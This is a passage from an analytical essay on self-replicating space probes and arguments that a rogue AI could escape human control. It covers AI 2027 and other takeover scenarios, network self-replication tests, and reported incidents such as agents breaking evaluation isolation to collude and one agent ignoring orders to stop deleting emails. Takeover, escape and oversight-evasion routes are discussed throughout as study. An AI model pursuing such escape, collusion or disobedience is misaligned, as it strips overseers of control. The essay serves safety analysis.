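This greatly reduces the danger from inherited mutations. Suppose the replicators use the trillion-bit program from the mutation example, with five sets of instructions and independent errors. Reaching 4.1 billion galaxies with about 50 billion stars each would require some 2 × 10²⁰ copies, of which about 2,000 would contain an error. Nearly all of those would be in the last generation, so they would have no descendants to inherit the error. *Space races*, a later paper that builds on the same plan, notes that direct launches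 give selection very few generations to work on, compared with the many produced by Hanson's short hops. Armstrong and Sandberg expected the small number of generations to make the project easier to control from the centre.

The makers, however, have very little time to change their minds. If they notice a mistake in the instructions after the six hours, every probe has already left. Other probes launched at the same speed will never catch them, but a radio order could. If the makers sent it one day after launch, it would overtake a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed about 99 days later. This helps only if the probe has a receiver and obeys the order.

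There would be some warning, since the preparations take three decades and use up a planet. But a civilisation might build a Dyson swarm for another reason, and then anyone who could use its power for a few hours could launch probes.

Armstrong and Sandberg thought somebody would probably launch the probes. Some groups would want to spread for religious or moral reasons, and others would want to escape their rulers. The rulers might launch "police probes" to get there first, even if they had no use for the territory, and a civilisation without internal conflict might still want to claim galaxies before aliens did. Everyone would prefer an empty universe to one that belonged to a rival, so everyone has a reason to hurry. This makes Sagan and Newman's refusal harder to maintain, because even people who dislike the probes have a motive for launching them.

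### The probe as an AI's tool

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers a superintelligent AI that controls a molecular assembler and faces no intelligent opposition. In time it could develop any technology it found useful, including the von Neumann probe, and by launching a single probe it could begin to colonise a large part of the reachable universe. Bostrom estimates that such probes could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at half the speed of light and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99 per cent of it. Both figures work out to about 50 billion stars for each galaxy in Armstrong and Sandberg's count.

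Bostrom argued that more matter and energy would help with almost any final goal, so the AI doesn't have to value expansion for its own sake. An AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, for example, could use the material in other galaxies to make more. His probes therefore multiply to serve the AI's goal, whereas the ones in his 2006 article had no purpose except copying themselves.

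This argument retains two premises of the older debate: one launch is enough, as Tipler and Brin had both said, and the machines grow by using whatever they find when they arrive. In a passage that Taylor and Dorin quote in *More Recent Developments*, Tipler had already written that once a probe reaches another solar system, "the entire resources of that solar system become available" to the species controlling it. Bostrom replaced the species with an AI that people had built and could no longer control.

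An AI can change its successors by designing them, so the danger no longer depends on mutation through copying errors. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin describe the self-improvement in Bostrom's book as "a kind of supercharged evolutionary process" and trace the idea back to the self-designing machines of Wright, Campbell and Dick. Accidental mutation would be a nuisance to the AI, which would have the same reasons as any human engineer to store several sets of instructions and compare them.

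The AI would also face the old problem of controlling probes many light-years away. A copy intelligent enough to build a Dyson swarm might decide to use it for a purpose other than the AI's. Bostrom's argument works best if a superintelligence can keep its copies loyal, perhaps by giving them all exactly the same goals, when the makers imagined in earlier arguments could not. That is plausible, since a superintelligence would understand its own design better than people understand theirs, but nobody has shown it. Even if the copies were disloyal, this would not help the original human makers, who would have lost control on Earth before the first launch.

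In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described how probes could help people settle distant planets. As Taylor and Dorin summarise it, the probes prepare a planet and then set up a superintelligent AI there, possibly using information sent from home. The AI assembles human embryos, or even adults, so that no one has to make the journey. Taylor and Dorin think this stretches credibility to the limit. The AI in this scenario works for people, and self-copying probes extend human reach in the same way that they would extend a hostile AI's.

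### If AIs take over, why is the sky empty?

AI takeover is a weak explanation for the Fermi paradox. If every civilisation eventually built a superintelligence that destroyed it, that would explain why we hear nothing from the makers, but we should still see their AIs spreading through the galaxies. An AI capable of defeating a whole civilisation could presumably build a probe, and most goals would give it a reason to.

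Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in a 2010 blog post that an AI that took over and went on to use the reachable universe can't be the Great Filter, because it would have passed through the filter itself. The definition in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (Hanson, 2021) supports her, since the filter is whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation "big and visible on astronomical scales". A civilisation of machines could fit that description as well as one of animals.

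Armstrong and Sandberg's results make it harder to explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Probes launched two billion years ago could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies even at half the speed of light. Probes launched five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light could have reached us from 388 million. They mention AI as one of the risky technologies that might destroy civilisations before they launch anything. To explain the absence of probes, however, AI would have to destroy every civilisation that could otherwise launch them, and Armstrong and Sandberg thought the dangerous period between acquiring such technologies and completing the launches might last only a few decades.

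One reply is that the AI may be too limited to survive on its own. It could, for example, help someone design a lethal virus and then stop working when nobody was left to run the power stations. This would leave a silent planet and no probes. But it could be the usual outcome only if AIs nearly always become able to kill their makers before they can survive without them.

An AI might also stay at home because its goals need only local resources, or to avoid creating distant copies that might become rivals, which is Sagan and Newman's reasoning. A single AI in charge of a civilisation could enforce its decision on everyone there, which no human government could be sure of doing, but the AIs of different civilisations would still have to reach the same decision independently.

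The AIs could also be here but hard to see. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing so openly. Probes might need just one Dyson swarm in the Milky Way, or a few small collectors on planets, before visiting every other star. If one early civilisation filled our region with probes and instructed them to keep newcomers quiet, that single decision could explain the silence everywhere. This explanation requires an AI that uses very little of the resources it controls and leaves Earth alone.

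A better reply is that the faster AIs expand, the weaker the evidence from an empty sky. If an AI a billion light-years away expands at 99 per cent of light speed, its probes arrive only about ten million years after the first light from its expansion. The sky looks empty until that light arrives, and soon after the probes arrive there may be nobody left to look. At half the speed of light, the probes would arrive a billion years after the light.

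Our civilisation may also be one of the earliest. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an argument that advanced life appears very rarely at first and then much more often. With at least as much habitable time ahead of the universe as behind it, we would be among the first one per cent of civilisations like ours, so there would be few older AIs to see.

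If civilisations are rare, the empty sky is very weak evidence about the danger from AI on Earth. Suppose that *N* civilisations, on average, have arisen in the region from which we could have seen an expansion by now, and that each had a probability *p* of producing an AI that spread visibly. The chance of seeing no expansion is about e^(−*Np*). When *N* is large, even a small *p* makes an empty sky very unlikely. But if *N* is only 0.1, the chance of an empty sky is 91 per cent even when *p* is 90 per cent.

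## What does the argument for irreversible AI escape claim today?

The argument that an AI could leave the Earth and put itself beyond human control for good has five premises:

1. A rogue AI gains enough industry to build what it needs without human help.
2. It launches a self-copying probe before anyone can stop it.
3. Nobody can catch the probe or recall it.
4. The probe can rebuild itself from the materials it finds.
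5. Its copies keep the AI's goals.

Writers rarely set out all five premises together. The first four would be enough for an irreversible escape, because people would have lost control of the probes even if the copies later changed their goals. The fifth, that the copies keep their goals, matters mainly because it gives the AI a motive, since an AI that expected its distant copies to turn on it would have less reason to launch them.

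### Where the 2025 scenarios put the probes

AI 2027, which the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, introduces the probes only at the end. An imaginary American company, OpenBrain, trains an AI called Agent-4 that secretly has its own aims. Agent-4 doesn't try to leave its data centre, because people are about to let it design its successor. The successor oversees a huge build-up of robots and weapons and makes a deal with its Chinese rival. In mid-2030 the AI that results from the deal kills almost everyone with biological weapons, then launches "Von Neumann probes to colonize space".

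In the scenario's other ending, people slow down and keep control of the American AI. A weaker, misaligned Chinese superintelligence agrees to cooperate in return for resources deep in space. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call this a favourable deal for the United States. But it gives the Chinese AI territory far from Earth, so people would have to rely on their own AI to monitor it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells a story much like the first ending. Its fictional AI, Sable, escapes its company's computers early on but still needs human workers and power stations for some time. By the end, humanity is dead and the planets have become raw material for factories, computers and probes to other stars. The argument that everyone on Earth dies doesn't depend on the probes, which extend the damage to any aliens in their way.

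William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought discuss space settlement in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They mostly leave AI takeover aside because others have covered it well. They worry that the first country or company to send self-copying probes to other stars could keep those stars indefinitely.

An act can be irreversible without a rogue AI. *The Case Against The Stars*, an online announcement of a book against space colonisation, counts launching von Neumann probes among "effectively irreversible" acts. The book urges people not to begin such acts until they can show that safeguards against suffering will last. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* repeats Brin's old warning that one civilisation's probe could destroy every other civilisation in a galaxy. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*,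 a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that a misaligned AI from Earth could endanger distant civilisations. A comment on the post adds that the real purpose of a warning would be to strengthen people's bargaining position with their own superintelligence, which couldn't be sure who was watching.

In both takeover stories, people lose on Earth first. None of these works depends on an AI fleeing people who could still stop it, although a probe would matter most to people in that case.

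### Industry of its own

Earlier writers on probes seldom had to explain how a machine would acquire an industry, because its makers already had one and chose to use it. The idea that a rogue AI could acquire its own industry comes from writing on AI, such as Yudkowsky's story of proteins ordered by email, and from fiction. Work on probes did supply the growth calculations. The NASA team of 1980 expected a lunar factory to produce machinery equal to its own mass in about a year, and AI 2027 gives roughly the same doubling time for a robot economy.

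In that scenario, people build the robot economy themselves. The American and Chinese AIs each warn their governments that the other side is developing terrifying weapons, and both governments set up special zones where an AI plans production. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and his colleagues defend this pace by pointing out that although the world economy doubles about every twenty years, a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and some plants and insects double their numbers in weeks.

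The comparison with a car factory favors the scenario, because a car factory doesn't make other car factories. It buys many of its parts and nearly all its machine tools. This is the problem of closure again, and the scenario eases it by letting the robot zones trade with everyone else. But an AI that has to trade with people still needs them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives this dependence as the reason a misaligned AI would not move against humans until about 2030, when it had automated enough of the economy to survive alone.

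So the AI has to depend on people for years without provoking them to stop it, which is a lot to ask. In AI 2027, researchers do find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Two changed votes would have reversed the decision. A few months later, people can still switch the AI off, but hardly any senior officials want to, because they rely on it so heavily that losing it would feel like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. The NASA team had the same worry about dependence when it wrote about unpluggability.

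Kokotajlo and his colleagues admit that by this stage they are guessing, like someone predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the start of rapid self-improvement moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing, and he later pushed his forecast back again, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. A delay would give people longer to notice the danger, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the year.

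### Launching before anyone can stop it

Tipler argued in 1980 that a single group could launch a probe without everyone's agreement. In today's argument, a rogue AI takes the place of that group. Whether it could launch a probe unnoticed depends on how much energy the launch needs.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. Accelerating one probe would take seven or eight hours of humanity's present energy use. But a one-kilogram probe carries hardly any fuel for stopping at a nearby star. Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne fission probe can stop, but accelerating it to half the speed of light would take most of a year of humanity's energy use, even with a perfectly efficient launcher.

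An AI could not hide a launch like that on Earth. It would have to build collectors and launchers in space, and people would see them going up unless the AI already controlled the telescopes.

A slow probe needs far less energy, and an AI might conceivably smuggle something like Tipler's chemical-rocket probes onto an ordinary launch. But a pursuer travelling at only one per cent of the speed of light would reach the nearest star in a little over 400 years, thousands of years before the probe, and could wait for it there. No method anyone has worked out so far would let the AI launch a probe that people might miss and would also struggle to catch.

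An AI that can launch a fast probe has probably won already. A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that whoever first starts building a Dyson swarm has a high chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate everyone else), unless advanced AI has already settled who dominates. If it has, the launch would result from humanity's defeat rather than cause it.

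Rules on launches might help in the remaining cases. *How to make the future better* suggests agreements that take effect only once AI has begun to improve itself very rapidly, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's economy. These agreements might limit how many objects anyone sends into orbit, or regulate the use of resources inside or outside the solar system. A rogue AI would presumably ignore such rules, but if nobody had permission to build a large launcher, people would recognise a new one as a sign of danger.

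### Chasing a probe

People could send something after a launched probe, but much of the older literature treats the probe as out of reach because news of a fault and the order to stop would both take years to travel.

Suppose a probe leaves at half the speed of light, and people launch a pursuer ten years later, when the probe is five light-years away. A pursuer at 0.6 of the speed of light gains a tenth of a light-year every year, so it catches up after 50 years, 30 light-years from home. A pursuer no faster than the probe never catches it. In general, if the probe travels at speed *v* and has a lead of *T* years, a faster pursuer at speed *w* needs *vT*/(*w* − *v*) years to catch it.

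| Probe's speed (share of light speed) | Pursuer's speed | Years to catch up after a ten-year lead | Distance from home in light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | – |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 500 | 255 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 0.99 | 1 (a radio order) | 990 | 990 |

The extra speed need not take a prohibitive amount of energy. Per kilogram, reaching 0.6 of the speed of light takes about 60 per cent more energy than reaching half of it. But if a probe leaves at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a pursuer can be only slightly faster.

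The table assumes that the pursuers know where the probe is. A small probe coasting with its engine off emits very little light or heat. If they know its direction only to within one degree, the error at 30 light-years is about half a light-year, or more than 30,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The probe could also change course slightly after launch. If the pursuer did find the probe, a collision would be enough to destroy it. At the speeds in the main example, each gram of the pursuer would hit with the energy of more than 200 tonnes of TNT.

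The table also leaves out copies. Several hundred star systems lie within 30 light-years, so the probe would probably stop at one well before the pursuer caught it in flight. If it stops at a star five light-years away, it arrives just as the pursuer leaves home, and the pursuer arrives eight years and four months later. REPRO needs a thousand years to build its first copy, so the pursuer would find a factory that had barely started growing. If the probe and all its copies could copy themselves every year, there would be 256 machines by then. Any that had already left for other stars would each have its own lead, and the pursuer would have to copy itself too to chase them all.

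Faster copying, which hardly affects how soon probes cross the galaxy, could therefore decide whether anyone can stop them at the first star.

People might do better to race the probe to other stars. In *Space races*, Sandberg concludes that when two groups compete for the universe and can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources completely pre-empts the other. If the AI's probe travels at half the speed of light and has a ten-year lead, human probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would still be first to every star more than about ten light-years away. The AI would be left with around ten star systems, which would be a permanent but small loss.

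People would then have to hold the stars they had reached. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that star systems probably favour the defender, because attackers have so far to travel and a defender could surround the system with dust. A milligram of dust would hit a spacecraft travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light with the energy of about 130 tonnes of TNT. They know of no standard treatment of the question and acknowledge that popular accounts of interstellar war usually favour the attacker. Dust would also protect an AI that reached a star system first, although it would do much less damage to a probe that slowed down before arriving.

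Makers who thought they might change their minds could use the same arithmetic as a precaution and launch only probes slow enough for later ones to overtake.

### Rebuilding from local materials

The premise that a probe can rebuild itself from materials it finds comes from older proposals, including Moore's seashore plants and Freitas's design for REPRO. Nobody has yet built a machine that can do this.

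The closest demonstrations resemble von Neumann's lake, where finished parts are nearby. In 2005 Hod Lipson and his colleagues at Cornell University built a robot from four motorised cubes. It assembled a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes, as long as people kept placing new cubes at set positions. The RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath at about the same time, produced a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts. Its owners still have to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the machine.

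In 2021, researchers in Vermont and Massachusetts got living material to do something similar. Small clumps of frog cells moved around a dish and swept loose cells into piles, and some of the piles grew into new clumps that did the same. The process usually died out quickly, but it lasted longer when a computer chose the shape of the first clumps. The researchers had to supply the loose cells.

Ellery is much more optimistic. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, he describes self-replication technology as "under development" and reports a way to 3D-print the circuits of a neural network. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, he argues that a probe could build nuclear reactors on the Moon from local resources, using Britain's early Magnox reactors as a model. Both would be important components, but nobody has combined such components into a system that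 makes all its own parts.

*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) is more cautious. The survey says a useful self-copying machine would need considerable computing power and very sophisticated manufacturing. It suggests starting with machines that copy only some of their parts and make a larger share as the industry around them grows. This is sensible on the Moon, where people can send the missing parts. A rogue AI's probe at another star would have to bring those parts with it, and would run out after a certain number of copies.

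The probe must also make hardware that an AI can run on. The machines that print the finest patterns on today's chips contain around 100,000 parts each, and they perform only one step of chipmaking. A superintelligence might well find a simpler way to make the hardware. Living things already build complicated machinery from common chemicals, so the premise doesn't violate any law of nature.

The information could weigh very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that two grams of storage as dense as DNA could hold maps of the connections in a million human brains, with room to spare. They see no obvious reason why a seed for a whole civilisation would have to weigh more than about ten grams. But a machine has to read the information and build from it, and the weight of that machine, which Freitas estimated at 443 tonnes, is uncertain.

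### Would the copies stay loyal?

Sagan and Newman worried that copies of a probe would mutate and stop following their makers' instructions. The argument for irreversible AI escape relies on the premise that an AI's copies will keep its goals, so their worry has become an objection to it.

*Rogue ASI Can’t Stay Aligned to Itself*, an online post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), suggests that a rational rogue AI might barricade itself on one planet or in an even smaller space instead of spreading to other stars. Any agent capable enough to run a distant star system is also capable enough to attempt its own takeover. If the AI appoints supervisors, any supervisor that rebels already has followers. If it supervises the agents itself, it has less capacity for everything else. And because nothing travels faster than light, distant agents could organise a revolt before the AI was able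 to react.

A commenter replied that the AI has no need to create agents with different goals. It could send an exact copy of itself to the next star, along with a fleet of less intelligent probes. For simpler jobs, it could cut a copy down to the minimum, check the result thoroughly, and have several such copies watch one another. It wouldn't have to catch every rebel, because loyal star systems would surround a single disloyal one.

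According to the post, even exact copies of the AI would diverge because they would face different circumstances. One of them might decide that it knew a better way to achieve the original goal and persuade others to agree. The original AI would have to defeat every revolt to avoid being overthrown.

Exact copying does less to prevent conflict than the commenter supposed, because its effect depends on the goal being copied. Two identical AIs that want the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible want the same thing, but if each wants to be in charge, they are rivals as soon as the second one starts running. Error correction can keep the instructions the same across an enormous number of copies, but it can't remove a conflict that the instructions create.

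Whether an AI would send out copies of itself also depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose it sends copies to a million star systems, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of rebelling. The chance of at least one rebellion is about 63 per cent. An AI that wants paperclips should probably accept this, since it would expect to lose one system and keep the rest. An AI that cares mainly about its own survival might not, especially if the rebel could grow strong enough to return and attack it.

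MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a regime could reduce drift by keeping a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI and continually replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. The regime could check that the replacements took place on Earth, but ten light-years away the local AI would have to replace itself, and it might refuse if it had already changed its mind.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 has the same difficulty while still on its developer's computers. It needs a successor that will serve its interests, but its own drives conflict, and it isn't sure which ones to pass on. It puts off most of these questions and gives Agent-5 a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4. The plan works in the scenario, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues had to assume that 300,000 superhuman copies of Agent-4, researching the problem at sixty times human speed, would be enough.

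Even if the post is right that fear would keep a rogue AI from spreading to other planets, the AI would still be a disaster for the people on its home planet.

### Escape across computer networks

An AI could also escape by copying itself onto other people's computers. This needs no factory or launcher, and programs that spread by themselves already exist.

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. The Morris worm, as it is now known, reached an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. Morris seems to have wanted it to spread quietly. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but he expected administrators to fake a "yes", so he made it ignore that answer one time in seven. This was so often that copies piled up until the computers were almost unusable.

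A friend of Morris's sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but it arrived too late to help much, partly because the worm had disrupted the network. The worm was in effect a runaway, with a faulty limit on copying and a recall order that didn't get through. Even so, programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it within a day or two, and administrators cleaned up their machines. They could do this because they knew where the computers were and could disconnect them.

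Unlike the Morris worm, an AI might change its plans in response to the people hunting it. Researchers have tested whether AI models could manage such an escape. In December 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely available models had made working copies of themselves, one in half of trials and the other in nine-tenths. The researchers had given the models access to their own files, so the trials tested copying more than escape. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a broader set of tests that also covered obtaining money and computing power. The best models managed many of the separate steps but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Models have improved greatly since then, so those failures are weak evidence of what the latest ones can do.

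In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

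This is strong evidence that isolation can fail and that hundreds of agents can cooperate without permission. It is weaker evidence for an irreversible escape, because agents that want to know how an evaluator scores them have no obvious reason to set up permanent copies elsewhere.

Four months before the break-in, the AI researcher Krueger (2026) described three smaller incidents in *Rogue AI is already here*. One AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk and ignored her orders to stop. A third reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger concludes that the debate over whether AIs could turn against people is over, and he wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. His examples show agents disobeying instructions. But the safety director stopped hers with the digital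 equivalent of pulling the plug, which would not work after an irreversible escape.

In Alvin Ånestrand's Rogue Replication scenario, a variant of AI 2027, AIs begin copying themselves freely across rented computers in mid-2026, though at first they are too limited to be a major threat. The AI Agent-4 breaks out in October 2027, after it discovers a plan to replace it with a safer version. While preparing the scenario, Ånestrand wrote *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, which compares four earlier stories of network escape. It covers how well each AI hides, how fast it improves and how it manages to act in the physical world, but doesn't discuss spacecraft.

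The stories differ on whether people could remove an escaped AI. In one, an AI called Clippy takes over a billion devices, and an attempt to lock down the internet causes a worldwide recession while many of the infected networks keep running. In another, an AI called U3 escapes without anyone noticing, so nobody tries to remove it. In a third, weaker AIs leak out, and countries respond by walling off their networks. Ånestrand expected Agent-4 to lie low after its escape to avoid provoking a countermeasure that could still threaten it, such as a global shutdown of AI chips.

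That countermeasure would have to be thorough, because one missed copy that can double every day could become a million copies within three weeks. In an exercise in Washington based on AI 2027, the players shut down AI around the world and still lost. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players' judgement decided that result, so it is evidence of what informed people fear rather than of what would happen.

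Unlike a probe that can supply itself from an asteroid, a program on a network can multiply only as far as there are computers to run it, and it depends on people to power and repair them. People could therefore still stop an AI that had escaped only onto the internet until it acquired an industry of its own, although switching off enough computers to be sure of removing it might cost more than any government would pay.

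## Did the probe stories shape these arguments or only illustrate them?

Arguments about irreversible AI escape can closely resemble berserker stories. In both, a machine gets beyond anyone's reach, spreads from star to star and outlasts the people who built it. But this resemblance doesn't prove that the stories shaped the arguments, because people may arrive at the same worry independently.

Influence could also mean several things, each leaving different evidence. A writer might take a premise from fiction, such as the idea that a weapon will carry on after its makers die, and build an argument on it. A historian would then look for a citation, an acknowledgment or the writer's recollection of the book that suggested it. Or the writer might already have the argument and mention berserkers only because readers know them. A historian can check this by removing the example and seeing whether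 the argument still works.

Stories might also affect what people expect danger to look like, even if nobody cites them. This influence is the hardest to detect, because people may not notice it in themselves. The best evidence would come from experiments comparing people who have just read a probe story with people who haven't, and the second best from surveys.

### Who had read what

Arbib may have come across something similar in fiction before he proposed self-copying probes in 1974. Freitas and Merkle suggest two possible sources: Saberhagen's first berserker collection and A. E. van Vogt's *The Voyage of the Space Beagle* (1950), in which self-copying factories eventually fill a galaxy. Van Vogt is the better guess, since reproduction plays so little part in Saberhagen's early stories, but nobody knows whether Arbib had read either.

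The physicist Michio Kaku had written that probes of this kind were the basis of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and that Stanley Kubrick cut an opening in which scientists explained them. Freitas and Merkle checked this claim and found no self-copying machines in the novel or the film. Clarke's original story, "The Sentinel" (1951), has a single alien object on the Moon. The monoliths first multiply in Clarke's 1982 sequel, after Arbib, Freitas and Tipler had all published, so any influence probably ran from the science to the fiction.

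Among writers on AI risk, Yudkowsky has left the clearest record of his early reading. According to an unfriendly article in the New Statesman (2025), he discovered transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, in Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*. The book is a nonfiction account of people with extravagant technical plans, including Moravec and Drexler. He learned about the "singularity", the point at which machines more intelligent than people make the future unpredictable, from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer.

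A comment on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, identifies the work as Vinge's "True Names". Its villain is an abandoned government security program that kept running and slowly became intelligent. This runaway machine is much closer than a berserker to an AI loose on a computer network. But Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have learned the danger from it, since for several years he wanted to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible, and only later concluded that it might kill everyone. The commenter wondered whether a different Vinge book would have brought him to the idea of safe AI sooner.

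The berserkers appear mostly as a name. In July 2021, Hanson drew attention to Forgan's predator simulations with the words "Berserkers don't explain Great Silence", evidently expecting his readers to know what a berserker was. A reader of Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), who was writing a paper about self-replicating killing machines, decided to credit Saberhagen with the concept and move on, because the novels contained little else of use. *Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013), a poster for an astronomy meeting, treats the same subject as a problem in game theory and calls it the "deadly probes scenario" in its subtitle.

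On LessWrong, *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI* also linked probes directly to Friendly AI, the effort to build AI with safe goals. The post pointed readers to Wiley's paper and noted that it discussed, in passing, some objections relevant to Friendly AI. One of the post's few comments read only "Bad Clippy", a joke about the AI that turns everything into paperclips. The commenter already had the AI argument in mind and recognised the runaway probe as related to it.

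Engineering papers left much firmer evidence of influence than fiction did. Bostrom cited Freitas's probe and Hanson's colonisation race, and Armstrong and Sandberg took their heaviest replicator from Freitas's design. These premises, or at least numbers, can be traced to a source. The best evidence for the fiction's influence is that one researcher thought Saberhagen deserved credit.

### Losing control without leaving home

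The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose control of a machine in the same room as them. He began with checkers programs, including one that learned from its games and could clearly beat the person who had written it after 10 to 20 hours of play.

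Wiener accepted that people might be able to understand anything such a machine did, but he worried that understanding would take them longer than the machine took to act. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. In the same way, people might be able to stop a machine but not know in time that they should. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

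His other example was a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He concluded that before people start a machine they can't interrupt, they must be sure its purpose is the one they really want. More intelligent machines would make this harder. He compared such machines to slaves whose owners want them both clever and obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

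Suppose a machine takes time *H* to do something irreversible, and its makers take time *D* to notice, understand and respond. They lose control whenever *D* is longer than *H*. Writers on probes usually make *D* long by putting the machine light-years away, whereas Wiener made *H* short by considering a machine fast enough to finish before its makers can respond, even if they are standing beside it. His argument therefore doesn't depend on spacecraft or self-copying.

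I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, reached the danger through a different argument. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, reasoned that a capable enough machine could design a better one, leading to an "explosion". The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and he thought the important thing was to make the machines aim to serve people. In 1965 he described the first "ultraintelligent machine" as the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

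The idea of an off switch is older still. In 1951, Turing imagined that people might keep machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*), 29 years before the NASA team asked whether a machine could defeat its switch.

Saberhagen's first berserker story, originally called "Fortress Ship", came out in January 1963, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. He therefore can't have given Turing, Wiener or Good the arguments they made before then.

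Other fiction might have shaped these arguments. Wiener complained that people dismissed Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind, although he thought the machines of Butler's time had been much less dangerous. He also retold "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and can't stop it, and "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener's argument didn't need either tale, because his bottle factory example makes the same point without magic. Good remarked in 1965 that the problem of controlling an ultraintelligent machine seldom came up outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Both men knew stories about machines, but they developed their arguments without using interstellar probes.

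### One conversation, or several?

Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) treats today's AI debates as the continuation of a conversation more than 150 years old. Some of the writers did draw on earlier ones or reply to them. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his work, which included "The Machine Stops" (1909), a story about people living underground who depend on a machine that repairs itself until its repair system breaks down. Wiener was answering Butler's critics, and Sagan and Newman were answering Tipler.

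But people also had similar ideas without passing them on. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, wrote a talk for a small debating club in Cambridge. He described a machine that learned from experience and might "make others like itself". Its descendants would vary slightly by accident, and those best at getting fuel would last longest. This is mutation and natural selection in a self-copying machine, about eighty years before von Neumann's lecture. The talk didn't appear in the scientific literature until 1994, so von Neumann and Saberhagen very probably hadn't heard of it.

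Marshall and Butler could think along the same lines because both knew Darwin's theory and lived among steam engines. Later writers could also have started from shared influences, such as computers, nuclear weapons or von Neumann's theory. When someone asks George Eliot's narrator where his ideas about machines came from, he replies that they seem to be flying around in the air "with other germs". Butler suspected Eliot of taking the ideas from *Erewhon*, but Taylor and Dorin think the truth is more complicated.

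Links are also easy to find in hindsight. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, judges that von Neumann's 1949 remark about an "explosive" process came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. But Burks didn't publish von Neumann's 1949 lectures until 1966, seven years after Good used the word "explosion", so if Good took it from von Neumann, he must have learned of the remark some other way. Similarly, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, another LessWrong post, describes its writer as "struck by the strong overlap" with the site's own discussions. That surprise suggests that people on the site had not learned their arguments from Wiener.

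In both the 2018 paper and *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin write that the old stories "strongly foreshadow" current interest in the singularity. This means that the stories came earlier and contain similar ideas, not that they caused the current interest. Their evidence for this claim is good, although they searched mainly in English. They also found that, of the early writers they reviewed, only Čapek seriously considered how people might control the machines' reproduction. Practical ideas such as copying limits and power cuts came mostly from engineers.

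### What the critics claim

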